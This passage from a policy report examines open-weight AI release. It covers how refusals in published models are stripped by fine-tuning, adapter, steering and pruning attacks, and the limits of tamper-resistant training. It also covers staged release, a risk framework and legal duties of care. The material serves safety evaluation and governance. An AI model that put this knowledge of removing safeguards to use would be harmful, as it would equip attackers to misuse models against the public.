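| Anyone with a copy that someone else has stripped | No protection | No protection | Protects unless the other person also restored the knowledge |

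Tamper-resistant training such as TAR makes some attacks on refusals harder, but in independent tests it did not stop easier ones. The strongest entries are therefore in the last column, and they apply to people without access to hazardous documents.

The hardware needed to run a large model also offers some protection. For example, Inkling, a 975-billion-weight model that Thinking Machines released in July 2026, needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory even in compressed form. That requires four or eight high-end data-centre chips, depending on the type, according to Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026). Tse and colleagues argue that such requirements concentrate the misuse of frontier open models among well-resourced actors. But people can rent the chips, and anyone who removes a large model's safeguards can offer the altered model to others as a service.

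How much the safeguard matters depends on who would cause the harm, which differs between fields. In biology, OpenAI's High threshold concerns help for novices. A novice may not know which papers to look for, so a model that lacks the relevant knowledge is a real obstacle. In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to expand their operations. The safeguards in the table are least likely to stop these attackers. Filtering out knowledge, the best safeguard, is also harder to use in cybersecurity, because it is hard to remove hacking knowledge without making the model worse at programming.

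For common crimes such as fraud, where the number of attackers matters a great deal, a developer can reasonably focus on the people a safeguard can stop, on the grounds that advanced attackers have other options, including models of their own. That argument is less persuasive when one competent group could cause a disaster, because stopping many incompetent groups would not make up for helping that one.

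### How long the protection lasts

Because one published copy can supply everyone, protection against less skilled attackers ends when a more skilled one shares a stripped model. Let s be the share of expected harm that comes from attackers the safeguard stops, t the time until someone shares a stripped copy, and T the time until equally dangerous models are freely available anyway. If the harm is spread evenly over T, and t is no longer than T, the safeguard prevents a share of about

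s · t / T

Suppose the safeguard stops attackers responsible for 60% of the harm, and rivals will catch up in 12 months. If someone publishes a copy with the safeguard removed after a week, the safeguard prevents about 1% of the harm. If that happens after six months, it prevents 30%. A stronger safeguard increases both the share of harm from attackers it stops and the time before a stripped copy appears, because fewer people can remove it.

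For ordinary refusals, t is very short. Özcan and colleagues count hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with refusals removed, published within months of its release. For knowledge filtered out of the training data, t could be longer, because a group that had gathered enough material to restore it might well keep the restored model secret. Nobody has observed this with a model dangerous enough to attract such a group.

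The formula probably undervalues short delays in cybersecurity. The first months after a new ability appears are likely to be the most harmful, because attackers can find flaws that defenders have not had time to fix. A safeguard that held for three months could therefore prevent more than a proportional share of the harm, if software companies used that time to fix flaws. But developers can get the same delay more reliably by keeping the weights on their own servers for three months.

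### Decisions that do not depend on the safeguard

The simplest alternative is to judge a model as if it had no safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Thinking Machines has since done something similar. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* says that nobody should treat refusals as a durable safeguard in an open-weight model. Before releasing Inkling and a smaller version, the company fine-tuned both to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tasks. It found no help for attackers beyond what existing open models offered.

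As Thinking Machines describes it, this test was narrower than OpenAI's. The company removed the refusals but does not mention training the models to become better at biology or hacking, and it reports its conclusion without scores. It also had four outside organisations test Inkling, including FAR.AI for dangerous knowledge and cyber skills. The company also asked whether the model's ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make existing dangers easier to exploit. This was sensible, because two models with the same test score can differ in how useful they are to an amateur.

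A full-access audit gives outsiders the weights and internal workings before release so they can run their own attacks. AISI considers worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning a crucial step before release. To judge the training method, OpenAI's reviewers received only a draft of the paper, unpublished details of the data and methods, and a one-hour question session. An auditor who could fine-tune the model might have found a better method than OpenAI's, or confirmed that there was no easy one. Audits still cannot rule out an attack that nobody has invented yet.

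Staged release postpones the irreversible step of publishing the weights. A developer might first let a few vetted organisations use the model through its servers, then the general public, then let customers fine-tune it there, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happens. Thinking Machines notes that hosted fine-tuning gives users many of the benefits of open weights while letting the company monitor them and revoke access. Hosted fine-tuning allows more misuse than a simple chat service, but less than published weights. It also lets defenders build tools. For example, the winners of a US government competition in AI cyber defence fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws.

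The best-known recent example is Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In August 2026 the company said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got access first. Z.ai also published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, said he knew of no Chinese developer that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

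The weights then came out under a permissive licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the policy of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Many users take longer than two weeks to install a fix, so the head start is short, and it helps only with flaws that partners find during the delay. Because new fixes keep appearing, a head start in August does little against the attacks on freshly published Firefox fixes that Epoch AI later reported.

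The last option is to withhold the weights of models above a certain level of danger. AISI calls this a strong defence against many of the risks of open release. OpenAI and Thinking Machines have not faced this choice with the models described here, because their tests put both models below the level that worried them. Wallace and colleagues warn that even small open models may reach High capability if progress continues, and that developers would then probably need new approaches, including ways to prevent harmful fine-tuning. Tamper resistance would be decisive only at that point, and a developer relying on it would need much stronger evidence than a test of a few hundred steps on an eight-billion-weight model.

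### The November 2026 framework

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and Z.ai, covers misuse and accidents, and only for open models near the current frontier. It leaves out the risk that people lose control of an AI system, because the two organizations see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes that risk worse.

Tse and colleagues list four considerations for setting a threshold: where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do once someone has modified it, and how well society can withstand the harm. Because an open model reaches every attacker at once, they conclude that a developer should treat it as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. Whether a given model is acceptable may change from year to year, depending on how well hospitals, software companies and others have prepared.

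Before release, they recommend both kinds of test that OpenAI used. A worst-case test measures what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights through fine-tuning, steering, pruning and other changes. A marginal test compares the result with existing tools and closed models. Releases that exceed the closed frontier need the most intensive evaluation, including a third-party audit, while those well below it need only simple checks. Developers should repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the training data, the model's tools or the form of release.

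The results place a model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Remaining risk is broadly acceptable, including from stripped or maliciously fine-tuned versions | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further measures | Release in stages, or give access only to vetted users or through the developer's servers |
| Red | The model crosses a red line for a field such as cyber offence or biological threats | Suspend release |

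Tamper resistance matters most for the green zone. A safeguard can help to put a model there only if it limits what modified versions can do, so a high refusal rate in the published version counts for very little. Tse and colleagues say that most current safeguards fail against at least some possible changes, and that estimates of an open model's remaining risk should therefore be more uncertain. In practice, this favours data filtering over refusals, and a low estimate of the model's capability over either.

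The framework presents GLM-5.3 as an example of choosing a suitable release channel. Z.ai helped write the framework, so it is citing its own decision as good practice. The example would be more informative if it specified what test result would have kept the weights private. The framework as a whole has the same weakness, because it calls for a "holistic judgment" across the four considerations and gives no numerical thresholds of its own. Two developers could follow it conscientiously and reach opposite decisions about the same model. It still improves on OpenAI's approach in one respect, by having developers periodically review whether a series of small increases has added up to an unacceptable risk.

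### The case for open release and the case for restriction

Supporters of open release think that people who use AI should be able to shape it. Thinking Machines argues that the people doing the work are the ones who know what AI should do. It also argues that without strong open models, expertise in training models could become concentrated in a few companies, leaving everyone else less able to understand, adapt or govern the technology. Tse and colleagues add that open weights help hospitals or agencies that cannot send data elsewhere, and speakers of languages that commercial developers neglect. Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims.

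Security can be a reason for open release, because defenders can run an open model on their own machines and adapt it to their systems without depending on a foreign company that might withdraw access. Studying open weights helped researchers learn how shallow refusal training is. Some supporters also cite the national interest. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta released the open-weight model Muse Glimmer in August 2026, argued in an essay that the US and its allies should lead the open-source field, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*.

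The benefits of open-weight AI are hard to measure. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but reports finding few studies of open-weight AI in particular.

Those who favour restriction emphasise that nobody can undo a release. Özcan and colleagues argue that the absence of a catastrophe so far is no evidence of safety, because abilities are advancing quickly and people may recognise a dangerous threshold only after a model that crosses it has been released and misused. They want developers to open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be managed. Without substantial progress on safety, they write in their opinion article, each new open model is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public". They propose tiered openness, with stricter conditions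 for more capable models and, in some high-stakes fields, weights available only to verified users. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by publicly warning about open models with cyber skills at or near the state of the art. OpenAI sells access to closed models with such skills, so it has a commercial interest in restricting open ones, just as Meta has a commercial interest in openness.

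Much of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. Supporters of openness tend to ask for evidence that a particular release would add danger, while supporters of restriction tend to ask for evidence that it would not. They also disagree about whether defenders or attackers gain more from the same model. Thinking Machines takes the middle position that, at each stage, a developer should choose the most open option the evidence supports.

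Better tamper resistance would narrow this disagreement in biology, where a developer might publish a generally useful model that remains unable to help with a few dangerous subjects. It would do less in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers need the same abilities.

### Legal duties and reasonable care

The law on foreseeable modification is least vague in the European Union. The EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models, whether open or closed, and a code of practice completed in July 2025 helps developers comply with it. Özcan and colleagues describe the code as voluntary. Because developers can't easily monitor open models after release, the code recommends that they concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to later users. Tse and colleagues report that for the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, the code requires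 evaluations, adversarial testing, incident reports and protection against cyberattack, even if the licence is open.

The EU rules also treat anyone who significantly changes a model's generality, abilities or systemic risk as the provider of a new model, with duties of their own. This is sensible for a company that builds a product on open weights, but it will have little effect on someone who anonymously uploads a copy with its safeguards removed.

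In the US, President Biden's 2023 order set safety standards and reporting requirements for developers of advanced AI, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable US framework specific to open-weight models, only voluntary guidelines from the standards agency NIST. Later federal or state rules may have changed this. China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to both open and closed models, but focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights. Recommendations from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, go further. According to Tse and colleagues, the committee wants model providers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and their security responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses.

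None of these rules, as described, sets a level of tamper resistance that a model must reach. Licence restrictions on use are no substitute. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, argue instead from general American liability law. Developers have a duty of reasonable care, which means taking reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. If malicious people can easily adapt a model to cause severe harm, its developer might be breaching that duty, and a tamper-resistant safeguard could help the developer meet it.

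The argument is strong on foreseeability. With thousands of stripped models in circulation, no developer can credibly claim not to have expected one. It is weaker on whether tamper-resistant training is a reasonable precaution. American courts sometimes compare the burden of a precaution, B, with the expected harm it would prevent. If the precaution lowers the probability of a loss L from p₀ to p₁, leaving it out is careless when

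B < (p₀ − p₁) · L

For TAR, B is large, because the model loses general knowledge, and p₀ − p₁ may be small, because adapter attacks that need little compute still worked. Filtering biology documents is easier to defend on this test, since B was small in *Deep Ignorance*. It is uncertain how a court would treat harm a third party caused with a modified copy, and Tse and colleagues consider responsibility in such cases unsettled. A developer that never tested its model with the refusals removed would probably be in the weakest position, because OpenAI and Thinking Machines have shown that a company can run such tests before release.
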